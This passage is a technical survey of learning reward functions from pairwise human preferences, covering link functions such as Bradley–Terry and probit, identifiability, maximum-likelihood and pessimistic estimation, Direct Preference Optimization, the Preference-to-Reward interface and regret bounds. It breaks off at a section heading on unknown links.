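# Learning Reward from Pairwise Preferences with a Known or an Unknown Preference Model

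## Comparisons, rewards and the link function between them

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system from people's comparisons of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores what the system does, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule that produces this number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that only roughly captures the goal often leads to behaviour that scores well without achieving it. A person who can't write the formula can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based methods collect such choices and either infer a reward from them or use them to improve the behaviour directly. Their best-known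 use is in training large language models, where the approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

To infer rewards from choices, a method needs an assumption about how people choose. Most methods assume a formula, the link function, that turns the difference in reward between two behaviours into the probability that a person prefers the first. The usual formula is the logistic function, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Human judgment may not follow it, and Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, call the assumption "arguably restrictive".

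### Trajectories, policies and queries

A system takes an action, its situation changes, and it acts again until the episode ends. The whole sequence of situations and actions is a trajectory, written τ. For a robot this may be a few seconds of movement, and for a language model it is a prompt and the response to it.

The total reward of a trajectory τ is its return, r(τ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the textbook version, in which the return is the sum of the rewards for each step, often with later steps counting for less. Zhang and Ying let r be any function of the whole trajectory, which suits cases where people judge behaviour as a whole.

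A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, one policy produces many different trajectories. The policy's value is the average return of these trajectories, V(π) = E[r(τ)], and the aim is to find the policy with the highest value.

In the preference setting, the system never observes r. It can only query a person, who sees two trajectories, τ1 and τ0, and names the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the trajectories were clips of one to two seconds from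 video games and simulated robots, and contractors averaged three to five seconds per query. They could also mark the clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

People do not always give the same answer to the same query, so a model of their answers has to be a model of probabilities. Nearly all the work on learning reward from comparisons starts from one equation:

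P(τ1 preferred to τ0) = σ(r(τ1) − r(τ0))

Here σ is the link function. It is increasing, so a trajectory is preferred more often when its lead in return is larger. It satisfies σ(0) = 1/2, so two trajectories with equal returns are each preferred half the time. Most authors also require σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), which makes the order of presentation irrelevant.

The equation allows the preference probability to depend on the two trajectories only through the difference in their returns. Two terrible responses whose returns differ by 1 must therefore have the same preference probability as two excellent responses whose returns differ by 1. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) showed how restrictive the Bradley–Terry model is by comparing the number of pairs with the number of free parameters. There are t(t − 1)/2 pairs among t items, and each could have its own probability, but the model determines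 all of these probabilities from t − 1 free parameters. For 100 responses, 99 parameters determine 4,950 probabilities.

### Three links and a win rate of 70%

Three links recur in the literature. In the table, p is the share of answers that favour τ1, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number.

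| Link | σ(x) | Reward difference implied by p | At p = 70% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry model) | 1/(1 + exp(−x)) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.847 | 2.197 |
| Probit (Thurstone model) | Φ(x) | Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.524 | 1.282 |
| Clipped linear, slope 1 | 1/2 + x, cut off at 0 and 1 | p − 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose that 70% of people prefer τ1 to τ0. Under the logistic link, the difference in reward is the log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. The probit link gives a difference of 0.524, and the linear link with slope 1 gives 0.2. The slope of the linear link is a convention. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, describe a version with slope 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1, which gives a difference of 0.4.

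The choice of link matters because the links differ in more than their units. A win rate of 90% implies a difference 2.59 times as large as a win rate of 70% does under the logistic link, 2.44 times as large under the probit, and exactly twice as large under the linear link. All three agree on ordinal information (which of two trajectories is better) but disagree on cardinal information (how large one difference is relative to another).

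The link functions also give different predictions. Suppose the second of three responses beats the first 70% of the time, and the third beats the second 70% of the time. The two reward differences add up, so the third should beat the first 84.5% of the time under the logistic link, 85.3% under the probit and 90% under the linear link. It would take a great many answers to tell the first two figures apart. Bradley likewise wrote that the logistic and Thurstone models give very similar results in applications, and he compared the choice between them to the choice between logits and probits in biological assay. The linear link differs more, particularly at the extremes. Once the reward difference reaches 1/2, it predicts unanimity, so larger differences do not change the answers further.

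### The noise behind the answers

One can take the link simply as a curve that fits. It also has an interpretation, the random utility model. Each time a person judges a trajectory, the impression is the true return plus some noise: r(τ1) + ε1 for one trajectory and r(τ0) + ε0 for the other. The person picks whichever impression is higher. That is τ1 exactly when ε0 − ε1 is smaller than r(τ1) − r(τ0), and therefore

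P(τ1 preferred to τ0) = P(ε0 − ε1 < r(τ1) − r(τ0)).

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noises, evaluated at the difference in return. This function is the link, so choosing a link means choosing a shape for the noise. If both noises are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail to the right, their difference has a logistic distribution and the Bradley–Terry model follows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this derivation for language models. Normal noise gives the probit link. A noise difference spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2 gives the clipped linear link, but no two independent noises with the same distribution can have such a difference, so the linear link is more a mathematical convenience than a description of how people judge.

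The idea dates to 1927, when Thurstone, a psychologist at Chicago, considered people who compare weights, shades of gray or specimens of handwriting in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. The same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two specimens are. The more often an observer confuses them, the closer together they lie on the scale. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are independent and equally large for all specimens, and the spread of a single specimen's fluctuations is the unit of the scale. The difference between two fluctuations has a spread √2 times as large, so a 70% win rate corresponds to 0.742 on Thurstone's scale instead of 0.524.

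For a single observer, Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of the psychological scale rather than as an assumption. He considered the scale an artificial construct, so it could be defined as the spacing of specimens that makes the fluctuations normal. He thought this definition could be tested, because the spacings obtained from different specimens should agree, and he expected only one shape of noise to pass. He wrote that demonstrating which shape it was would be "perhaps the most fundamental discovery" in psychological measurement. He had no such demonstration and settled on the normal curve because it agreed closely with the data.

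When a group of people judges, the noise can also reflect differences between them. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, describe a utility with a public part that everyone shares and a private part specific to each person. Under this interpretation, a 70% win rate may mean that 30% of people firmly hold the opposite view. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes the randomness to annotators' biases and notes that the same formula follows if the scoring is exact and the items' performance varies. The win rate of a single pair cannot distinguish these cases.

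Thurstone thought the extension to groups was safe as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. The paper that gave the Bradley–Terry model its name contained an example of such a split, which Bradley later reproduced. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second taster chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled result, 8 of 20, looks like near-indifference, although the first taster mostly rejected the diet and the second mostly chose it.

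### Shift and scale

Two features of the reward stay out of reach of comparisons even when the link is known exactly.

Adding a constant c to the return of every trajectory leaves the differences between returns unchanged. The preference probabilities therefore stay the same, and no number of comparisons can determine c. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, since every policy's value rises by c and their ranking stays the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero, and Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, add a free constant to the set of rewards that their method considers. For language models, both responses in a query answer the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant, and the learned rewards of answers to different prompts are not comparable.

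The constant must be added to the whole return. A constant added to every step also cancels when the two clips are equally long, so comparing such clips cannot reveal it. But if full episodes vary in length, a per-step bonus favours longer ones, which can change which policy is best.

The other property of the reward that comparisons leave undetermined is its scale. If the steepness of the link is a separate number γ, the preference probability is σ(γ[r(τ1) − r(τ0)]). Zhang and Ying describe γ as the judge's expertise, since a larger γ means that a small difference decides the answer more reliably. Doubling every reward and halving γ leaves every probability unchanged. Under the logistic link, for example, a 70% win rate fits both a difference of 0.847 with γ = 1 and a difference of 8.47 with γ = 0.1. The data therefore can't distinguish a careful judge of small differences from a careless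 judge of large ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same observation in terms of temperature, the inverse of steepness. Most methods set γ = 1, which amounts to choosing a unit of measurement, much as Thurstone did with the spread of his fluctuations.

Multiplying the whole reward by one positive factor does not change which policy has the highest value, but it does matter when the objective includes another term. RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference policy, the model from which training starts. Doubling the reward then has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty. If the noise differs from prompt to prompt, so does the unit of reward. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the noise on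 any one prompt by the same positive factor leaves every preference probability unchanged.

### From taste tests to language models

Ralph Bradley came to the subject from sensory testing, where people compare foods and no instrument can measure the result. In 1952 he and Milton Terry gave each item a positive worth w and set the probability that item 1 beats item 0 at w1/(w1 + w0). With r = ln w, this is the logistic link. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had apparently proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929, as Bradley acknowledged. Bradley's worked example is a taste test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons. The fitted worths of the first two versions are 0.108 and 0.519, a difference in r of 1.57. The model predicts that the first version should win about 24 of its 140 comparisons with the second, and it won 28.

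Computer scientists took up the link function in studying dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one wins. Busa-Fekete and colleagues credit Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims with the 2009 version, in which a link function, in their case the logistic function, connects hidden utilities to win probabilities. A dueling bandit is preference-based reinforcement learning with trajectories one step long, and Wang and colleagues trace many of the later field's assumptions to dueling bandits. Kaufmann and colleagues report that two groups independently extended the idea to longer trajectories in 2011.

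Then Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks. They used the logistic formula on the summed reward of each clip and found the reward that best explained the answers by maximum likelihood. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment was enough to learn complex tasks. They modified the logistic link by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer. This changes the link to 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(−x)), which stays between 5% and 95%. Under this link, a 70% win rate implies a reward difference of 0.956, more than a tenth larger than under the plain logistic link. The plain version became standard in language-model training, and Liu and colleagues still present it that way in 2026.

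### A ladder of assumptions

There are several intermediate positions between fully trusting a formula and using none. Each row of the table assumes less than the row above it.

| Assumption | Probability that people prefer τ1 to τ0 | What a win rate then means |
|---|---|---|
| Link fully known | σ(r(τ1) − r(τ0)), with σ given | One definite difference in reward |
| Link known up to its steepness | σ(γ[r(τ1) − r(τ0)]), with γ > 0 unknown | A difference in reward, in an unknown unit |
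| Link unknown, but increasing and the same for all pairs | σ(r(τ1) − r(τ0)), with σ unknown | A higher win rate means a larger difference |
| Noise varies by pair but favours neither side | Above 1/2 exactly when r(τ1) > r(τ0) | The majority prefers the higher reward; the size of the majority is no guide |
| No reward at all | Any number between 0 and 1 | Only how people answer on that pair |

The step from the third row to the fourth gives up a property that Busa-Fekete and colleagues list as strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a majority prefers τ2 to τ1 and a majority prefers τ1 to τ0. With one increasing link for all pairs, the majority for τ2 over τ0 must be at least as large as either of the other two. When the noise varies by pair, it can be smaller. For example, a response that is slightly better on average than a bland one but divides opinion sharply may beat a poor response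 only narrowly, while the bland one beats the poor response almost every time.

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives a numerical example of the effect of varying noise. Specimen B fluctuates 1.5 times as much as specimen A, and C fluctuates 1.5 times as much as B. B lies above A by the spread of A's fluctuations, and C lies above B by the spread of B's. The second gap is therefore 1.5 times the first, yet the better specimen wins 71% of the time in both pairs. Applying the same link function to both win rates would lead to the false conclusion that the gaps are equal.

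Some current methods try to learn the noise along with the reward. In the probit case with spreads s1 and s0, the probability becomes Φ((r(τ1) − r(τ0))/√(s1² + s0²)). *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents this formula alongside the logistic one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fits an average reward and a spread for every response. These models make stronger assumptions than the fourth row, since they assume the shape of the noise and learn only its size.

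In the last row, majority preferences may form a cycle, with τ2 beating τ1, τ1 beating τ0 and τ0 beating τ2. No reward can reproduce this cycle, because returns are numbers and the order of numbers is transitive. The highest-value policy is then undefined, so a method needs another goal. Wang and colleagues use the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

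## Learning the reward when the link is known

When σ is known, each answer is a noisy measurement of a difference in return, so learning the reward becomes a regression problem. Some applications have only a fixed dataset of comparisons, while in others the learner explores and chooses what to show people as it goes. The regression is much the same in both settings, but a fixed dataset may lack comparisons the learner needs, and an interactive learner has to use people's time sparingly.

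### From answers to a loss

Take n comparisons, and write τw for the trajectory that the person preferred and τl for the other one. Under a candidate reward r, the recorded answer had probability σ(r(τw) − r(τl)). If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these n numbers, and maximum-likelihood estimation picks the reward that makes the product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

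L(r) = −Σ ln σ(r(τw) − r(τl))

For the logistic link, each term is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−[r(τw) − r(τl)])). A pair that the candidate reward ranks correctly by a margin of 0.847 adds 0.357 to the loss, and one it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds 1.204.

Suppose many people compare τ1 with τ0, and a share p of them prefer τ1. As a function of the reward difference x = r(τ1) − r(τ0), the average logistic loss has slope σ(x) − p, so it is smallest where σ(x) = p, which is the difference implied by the win rate. Most datasets contain only one answer per pair, so there is no win rate to convert into a reward difference. One reward function must then be fitted to all pairs together, which only works if the trajectories' rewards share parameters.

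The simplest class of this kind is linear, with r(τ) = θ·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a known list of d features and θ holds the unknown weights. As Liu and colleagues note, fitting θ is then ordinary logistic regression with the difference in features as the input. For a language model, φ can be the network's internal summary of a prompt and response, which has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

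Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded the error of this estimate. Let Σ be the average over the dataset of the matrix (φ(τ1) − φ(τ0))(φ(τ1) − φ(τ0))ᵀ. If Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate θ̂ satisfies

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (α² n)),

where C is a constant and α is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences over the pairs in the dataset. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and so does halving α. The slope matters because an error of e in a win rate becomes an error of up to e/α in the reward difference once the link is inverted.

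The bound can't be taken entirely literally, for two reasons. First, it assumes that φ is fixed, but developers usually train the whole network along with θ. Second, Zhu and colleagues evaluate the slope at LB, where L bounds the length of a feature vector and B bounds the length of θ, but the difference between two rewards can reach 2LB. Their theorem on rankings uses 2LB.

A common shortcut is to split rankings into pairs and fit the reward model with the pairwise loss. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model of 2022, splitting each human ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, but Zhu and colleagues proved that the estimate still converges. Maximising the likelihood of the full ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance in large samples.

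### Coverage and caution

The error bound applies to reward differences like those in the data. A policy trained on the learned reward favors the trajectories with the highest estimates, which may be rare in the data. Suppose response A beats a baseline in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, while response B beats it in their only comparison. Maximum likelihood puts A's reward 0.847 above the baseline's and B's as far above it as the class of rewards allows. A policy that maximizes these estimates chooses B because of a single comparison.

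A pessimistic method ranks responses by the lowest reward still consistent with the data. In the example, a one-sided 95% confidence limit puts A's lead at 0.74 or more and B's at −2.94 or more, so the method chooses A. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward no matter how large the number of comparisons, n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

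Their general guarantee multiplies the estimation error by a coverage term,

‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖,

where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the best policy and v is a reference vector of the analyst's choice. The term is large when the best policy differs from the reference in a direction that the compared pairs rarely varied. The reference is necessary because comparisons carry no information about the level of the reward. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them reveals only the weight of the second feature. Without a reference, the uncertainty about the first weight counts against both responses and makes the bound useless, although it cannot affect the choice between them. With v = (1, 0) the problem disappears. Zhu and colleagues recommend the feature vector that is most common in the data.

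Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to any class of rewards, including rewards of whole trajectories, and to any known increasing link. Their algorithm keeps every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the maximum. For each policy it then finds the candidate that makes the policy look worst relative to a reference distribution of trajectories, and it returns the policy whose worst case is best. To come within ε of a target policy's value, the number of comparisons it needs is of order

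C² · (complexity of the reward class) / (α² ε²),

where C measures how well the data cover the target policy. For a linear reward the complexity is about d, and the result matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. If the reference is the behaviour in the dataset itself, the returned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that behaviour. The worst-case search is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the hard constraint on the candidate rewards with a penalty.

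They also found that learning from comparisons of whole trajectories requires data that cover the target policy's trajectories. In ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, where the reward of every step is recorded, it is enough for the data to cover each step of the policy. For example, suppose an episode has two steps with actions 0 and 1, and the dataset contains only the trajectories (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each action occurs at each step half of the time. Whether action 1 is one point better or one point worse than action 0 at both steps, the two trajectories have equal returns, and people choose between them at random. The best trajectory is (1, 1) in the first case and (0, 0) in the second, but no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Recorded step rewards would distinguish them.

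The gap grows quickly with the length of the episode. Zhan and colleagues proved that even when every action at every step is at most C times as likely under the target policy as in the data, some trajectory of H steps can be C^H times as likely. For C = 2 and H = 20, that is a factor of about a million.

Full pessimism is rare in practice, but the KL penalty of RLHF has a partly similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses that the dataset contains. Zhu and colleagues present their analysis as a rationale for such penalties. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) makes the connection exact in one setting. The method first imitates expert demonstrations, then collects comparisons of trajectories from the imitating policy and fits a reward. It then optimises that reward with a KL penalty toward the imitating policy, without searching over worst cases. The number of further episodes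 it requires falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, just as it does when the learner observes rewards. The result requires near-optimal experts, because their behaviour determines what the data cover.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The KL penalty also makes it possible to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that the penalised problem has a solution simple enough to substitute into the logistic loss. Write x for the prompt and y for the response. For each prompt, the objective is to maximise

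E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where the average is over responses from π, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a policy that reweights the reference by the exponential of the reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective becomes β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

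This formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute Z(x). But solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels from the difference between their rewards. Substituting that difference into the logistic loss leaves a loss that contains only policies:

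−Σ ln σ(β ln[π(yw|x)/π_ref(yw|x)] − β ln[π(yl|x)/π_ref(yl|x)])

Minimising it trains the language model directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new responses during training.

The logistic link enters only at the last substitution. The earlier steps hold for any reward, so the same derivation with another known link would give a different loss. The choice of link affects how far the policy moves from the reference model. If 70% of people prefer one response to another and β = 0.1, the logistic link implies that the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between the two by exp(0.847/0.1), or about 4,800. The probit link would give a factor of about 190. Changing β would compensate for only part of the difference between the links, because they differ in shape as well as scale.

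The cancellation requires a problem with a single step or with deterministic transitions. Writing a response token by token meets this condition, because the next situation is the text so far plus the chosen token. A robot on a slippery floor doesn't meet it, because its policy controls the probabilities of actions but not of slips, and so can't reweight whole trajectories as the formula for π_r requires. With a penalty at every step, the return of a trajectory equals a constant for the starting situation, plus β times the summed log-ratios of the action probabilities, plus a luck term, which sums how much better or worse each new situation was than expected. Two trajectories with the same start have different luck, and this difference remains when one return is subtracted from the other.

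Rafailov and colleagues proved that, within its setting and under mild conditions, DPO can represent every reward as β ln(π/π_ref) for some policy π, up to a constant for each prompt. The gradient of its loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the usual two-stage training on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

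DPO is maximum likelihood after a change of variables, so its only allowance for uncertainty about the reward is the KL penalty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a monograph on the field's mathematics, describes a remedy called value-incentivized preference optimization. It adds a term to the loss for the value that the best policy would achieve under the fitted reward. For a fixed dataset, the term favours rewards that make this value low, so the method is pessimistic. When the learner can collect more comparisons, the sign is reversed and the method is optimistic. Adding a constant to the reward on any prompt would change this value without changing the likelihood, so the method subtracts the average reward of a fixed comparison policy. After the same substitution as in DPO, the added term becomes a single KL term, which pulls the trained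 policy toward the comparison policy in the pessimistic case and pushes it away in the optimistic one.

### The Preference-to-Reward interface

A learner that interacts with its environment can fill gaps in its data, but it has to decide which trajectories to ask a person about. If it asks about every trajectory, the human workload grows with the length of training, and training pauses for each answer. Learning the whole reward beforehand avoids these pauses, but collecting suitable trajectories for this is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

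Wang and colleagues put an intermediary between the people and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithm runs as if it received rewards, and the intermediary, the Preference-to-Reward interface, produces them. It starts with a class of candidate rewards that contains the true one (realizability) and with one fixed trajectory τ0, which a random policy generates. The set of candidates still in play is the confidence set. Whenever the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface goes through these steps:

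1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the stored label.
2. Otherwise it computes r(τ) − r(τ0) under every candidate in the confidence set. If the results all lie within a small tolerance of one another, it returns one of them as the label, and nobody has to answer anything.
3. If the candidates disagree by more than that, it requests m comparisons of τ with τ0 and takes the share of answers that favour τ.
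4. It inverts the link, which means finding the difference x between −H and H for which σ(x) comes closest to that share. H is the largest possible return.
5. It removes from the confidence set every candidate whose differences stray too far, in total squared error, from the labels obtained so far. Then it returns x.

All labels are relative to τ0, so they share a harmless unknown constant. Step 4 requires the known link. Without it, a share of 70% would not correspond to any particular number, and Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to determine, even with only two candidate links.

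The theorem assumes that the reinforcement-learning algorithm tolerates errors of up to g in its rewards and that the slope of σ is at least α everywhere between −H and H. The algorithm then finds a policy within ε of the best in the same number of episodes it would need with real rewards. The number of comparisons is of order d²/(α²g²), up to logarithmic factors.

Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward class. It is the length of the longest possible list of trajectories in which, for each entry, some pair of candidate rewards disagrees noticeably on that entry but nearly agrees on all the earlier entries taken together. For a linear reward, d is roughly the number of features. If each situation and action has its own separate reward, d is roughly the number of situations times the number of actions.

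The formula follows from the steps. Step 3 runs only when the candidates disagree, which can happen about d times. Each time, the interface needs enough answers to make the label accurate to within a fraction of g. Inverting the link magnifies errors by up to 1/α, and the error of an average of m answers shrinks as 1/√m, so m has to grow as 1/(α²g²). The proof needs another factor of d in m because the squared errors of all the labels add up in step 5.

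For a problem with S situations, A actions and H steps in which people compare single steps, Wang and colleagues obtain bounds of about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. Learning from preferences therefore requires no extra interaction with the environment, but the bound on comparisons exceeds the bound on episodes by a factor of SA/(Hα²), which is often larger than 1. The method needs fewer comparisons than asking about every trajectory when there are many episodes and the reward is simple, for instance when a few features determine the reward in an environment with very many situations.

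The m answers in step 3 must also be independent draws from σ. One person who sees the same two clips a hundred times will remember the first answer. Asking m different people avoids this problem, but the win rate then also reflects disagreement between them, which the link must also describe. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about independence in their extension to rankings of K items, where a single ranking would have to contain many independent comparisons of copies of the same two items.

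### How small the slope becomes

The constant α appears in every guarantee so far, and it can be very small for the usual link, the logistic function. The slope of this function at x is 1/(2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)). It equals 1/4 at zero and falls roughly as exp(−x), so the slope is smallest at the largest reward difference that can occur. The last column gives the factor by which the slope multiplies the number of comparisons in the bounds.

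| Largest difference in return | Answers favouring the worse trajectory | Smallest slope α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 485 million |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.000000002 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Under the logistic link, the worse trajectory wins about once in 22,000 comparisons when the difference in return is 10. A thousand answers will most likely be unanimous, as they probably would be at a difference of 12 or 15. The probit link flattens even faster, with a slope that shrinks in proportion to exp(−x²/2). The clipped linear link has a slope of zero beyond its cut-off, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues covers it only if the cut-off lies outside the range of returns.

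This problem particularly affects the Preference-to-Reward interface because it compares every trajectory with a single trajectory τ0 from a random policy. As training progresses, the trajectories of interest beat τ0 almost every time, so the comparisons give less and less information about how good those trajectories are. Comparing good trajectories with each other would keep the reward differences small, where the link is steep, but errors would add up along the chain of comparisons back to τ0.

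Noisier judges can also help. If the link is σ(γx), where a smaller γ means a noisier judge, the smallest slope is of order γ·exp(−γH), which approaches zero when γ is either very large or very small. For a given H, the exact smallest slope peaks at about 0.22/H when γ ≈ 1.54/H, and the best possible trajectory then beats the worst in 82% of comparisons. For H = 10, this choice of γ reduces 1/α² from 485 million at γ = 1 to about 2,000.

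Another remedy is to ask people to compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons of two actions in the same situation, applying the link to the difference between the returns that each action would bring if the system behaved optimally afterwards. These returns rarely differ by as much as those of two whole trajectories can, so the relevant range of the link is narrower and its slope is larger. However, the people answering have to judge what would follow each action under optimal behaviour, which they may not know.

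The factor 1/α appears in upper bounds, which describe what particular methods achieve in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds, which apply to every possible method, and these do not contain the factor. The lower bounds match the upper bounds in their dependence on the number of comparisons and on coverage, but they do not establish how many more comparisons a flat link requires. Learning may therefore not need exponentially many.

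### Regret under a known link

Other work measures how much value the learner loses while it is learning. In each of T episodes, the learner runs two policies and a person compares the resulting trajectories. The regret of an episode is the value of the best policy minus the average value of the two policies run, and the total regret is the sum over all episodes. If the total regret grows as √T, the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many episodes.

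Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, proved a bound of this kind for the logistic link and a reward that is linear in d features of the whole trajectory. They first assume that the learner knows how actions change the situation. Their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and discards every policy that another one beats by more than the remaining uncertainty. From the rest it runs the two policies whose difference in expected features is the most uncertain. The regret is of order

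d√T · (1/α + BW),

up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the length of the feature vectors and W the length of the weights. The summary of the result in their abstract leaves out 1/α, but the theorem contains it as an explicit factor. When the environment is unknown, further terms appear that grow with the numbers of situations and actions.

Their algorithm has to search a very large set of policies, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently in general. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, credit Wu and Sun (2023) with the first practical algorithm for linear environments, where rewards and transitions are both linear in known features. Wu and Sun's algorithm explores by adding random noise to its estimates, so it does not need to search over policies.

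Two results from 2026 go beyond linear rewards. Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, prove √T regret for general classes of functions, using a complexity measure that accounts both for the length of the trajectories and for the fact that the feedback is comparative. In linear environments, their bound is of order

dH√T · max(H^(3/2), 1/κ),

where κ is a problem-dependent constant that appears to play the part of α. Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numeric rewards. This holds for the growth in T. But if κ is the smallest slope of the logistic link over returns up to H, then 1/κ exceeds H^(3/2) for every H. At H = 10 the two numbers are about 22,000 and 32, so the link would determine the size of the bound.

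Pavlovic and colleagues use kernels, functions that measure how similar two situations are, to handle smooth rewards and transitions that need not be described by a short list of features. One bit of feedback per episode is enough for the average regret to go to zero, and the running time is polynomial in the number of episodes. The regret grows faster than √T, at a rate that depends on how smooth the functions are. At a middling smoothness, where the eigenvalues of the kernel fall as the inverse cube of their rank, it grows as T^(5/6), so cutting the average regret tenfold takes a million times as many episodes. The slope of the link still matters, and Pavlovic and colleagues note that a large value of 1/α over the range from −H to H means a flat link and poor learnability.

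In the online version of value-incentivized preference optimization, the KL penalty is a second source of exponential growth in the regret bound. For a linear reward bounded by r_max and a KL penalty of strength β, Chen and colleagues give a bound that grows as √T but contains the factor exp(2r_max + r_max/β). With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000, and nearly all of it comes from the term r_max/β. That term is large when the penalty is weak, because the policy can then move far from the responses that the reference model produces. Chen and colleagues also describe a refinement by Li and Yan (2025), who replace the fixed comparison policy with the current one and draw the two responses from successive policies. For a finite set of responses, their regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or T^0.524 at β = 0.1, and depends only polynomially on the other quantities.

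## What comparisons can reveal when the link is unknown

The methods of the last section all require the analyst to supply the link σ. Suppose instead that the analyst knows only that σ is increasing, that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), and that the same σ applies to every pair. Suppose also that people have given enough answers for the analyst to know every pair's exact win rate. Any remaining uncertainty is then a failure of identification, because more answers cannot reduce it.

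*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive dataset is enough to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the two rewards differ. By this standard, how much harm an unknown link does depends on what the policy has to decide.

### Decisions that need only an order

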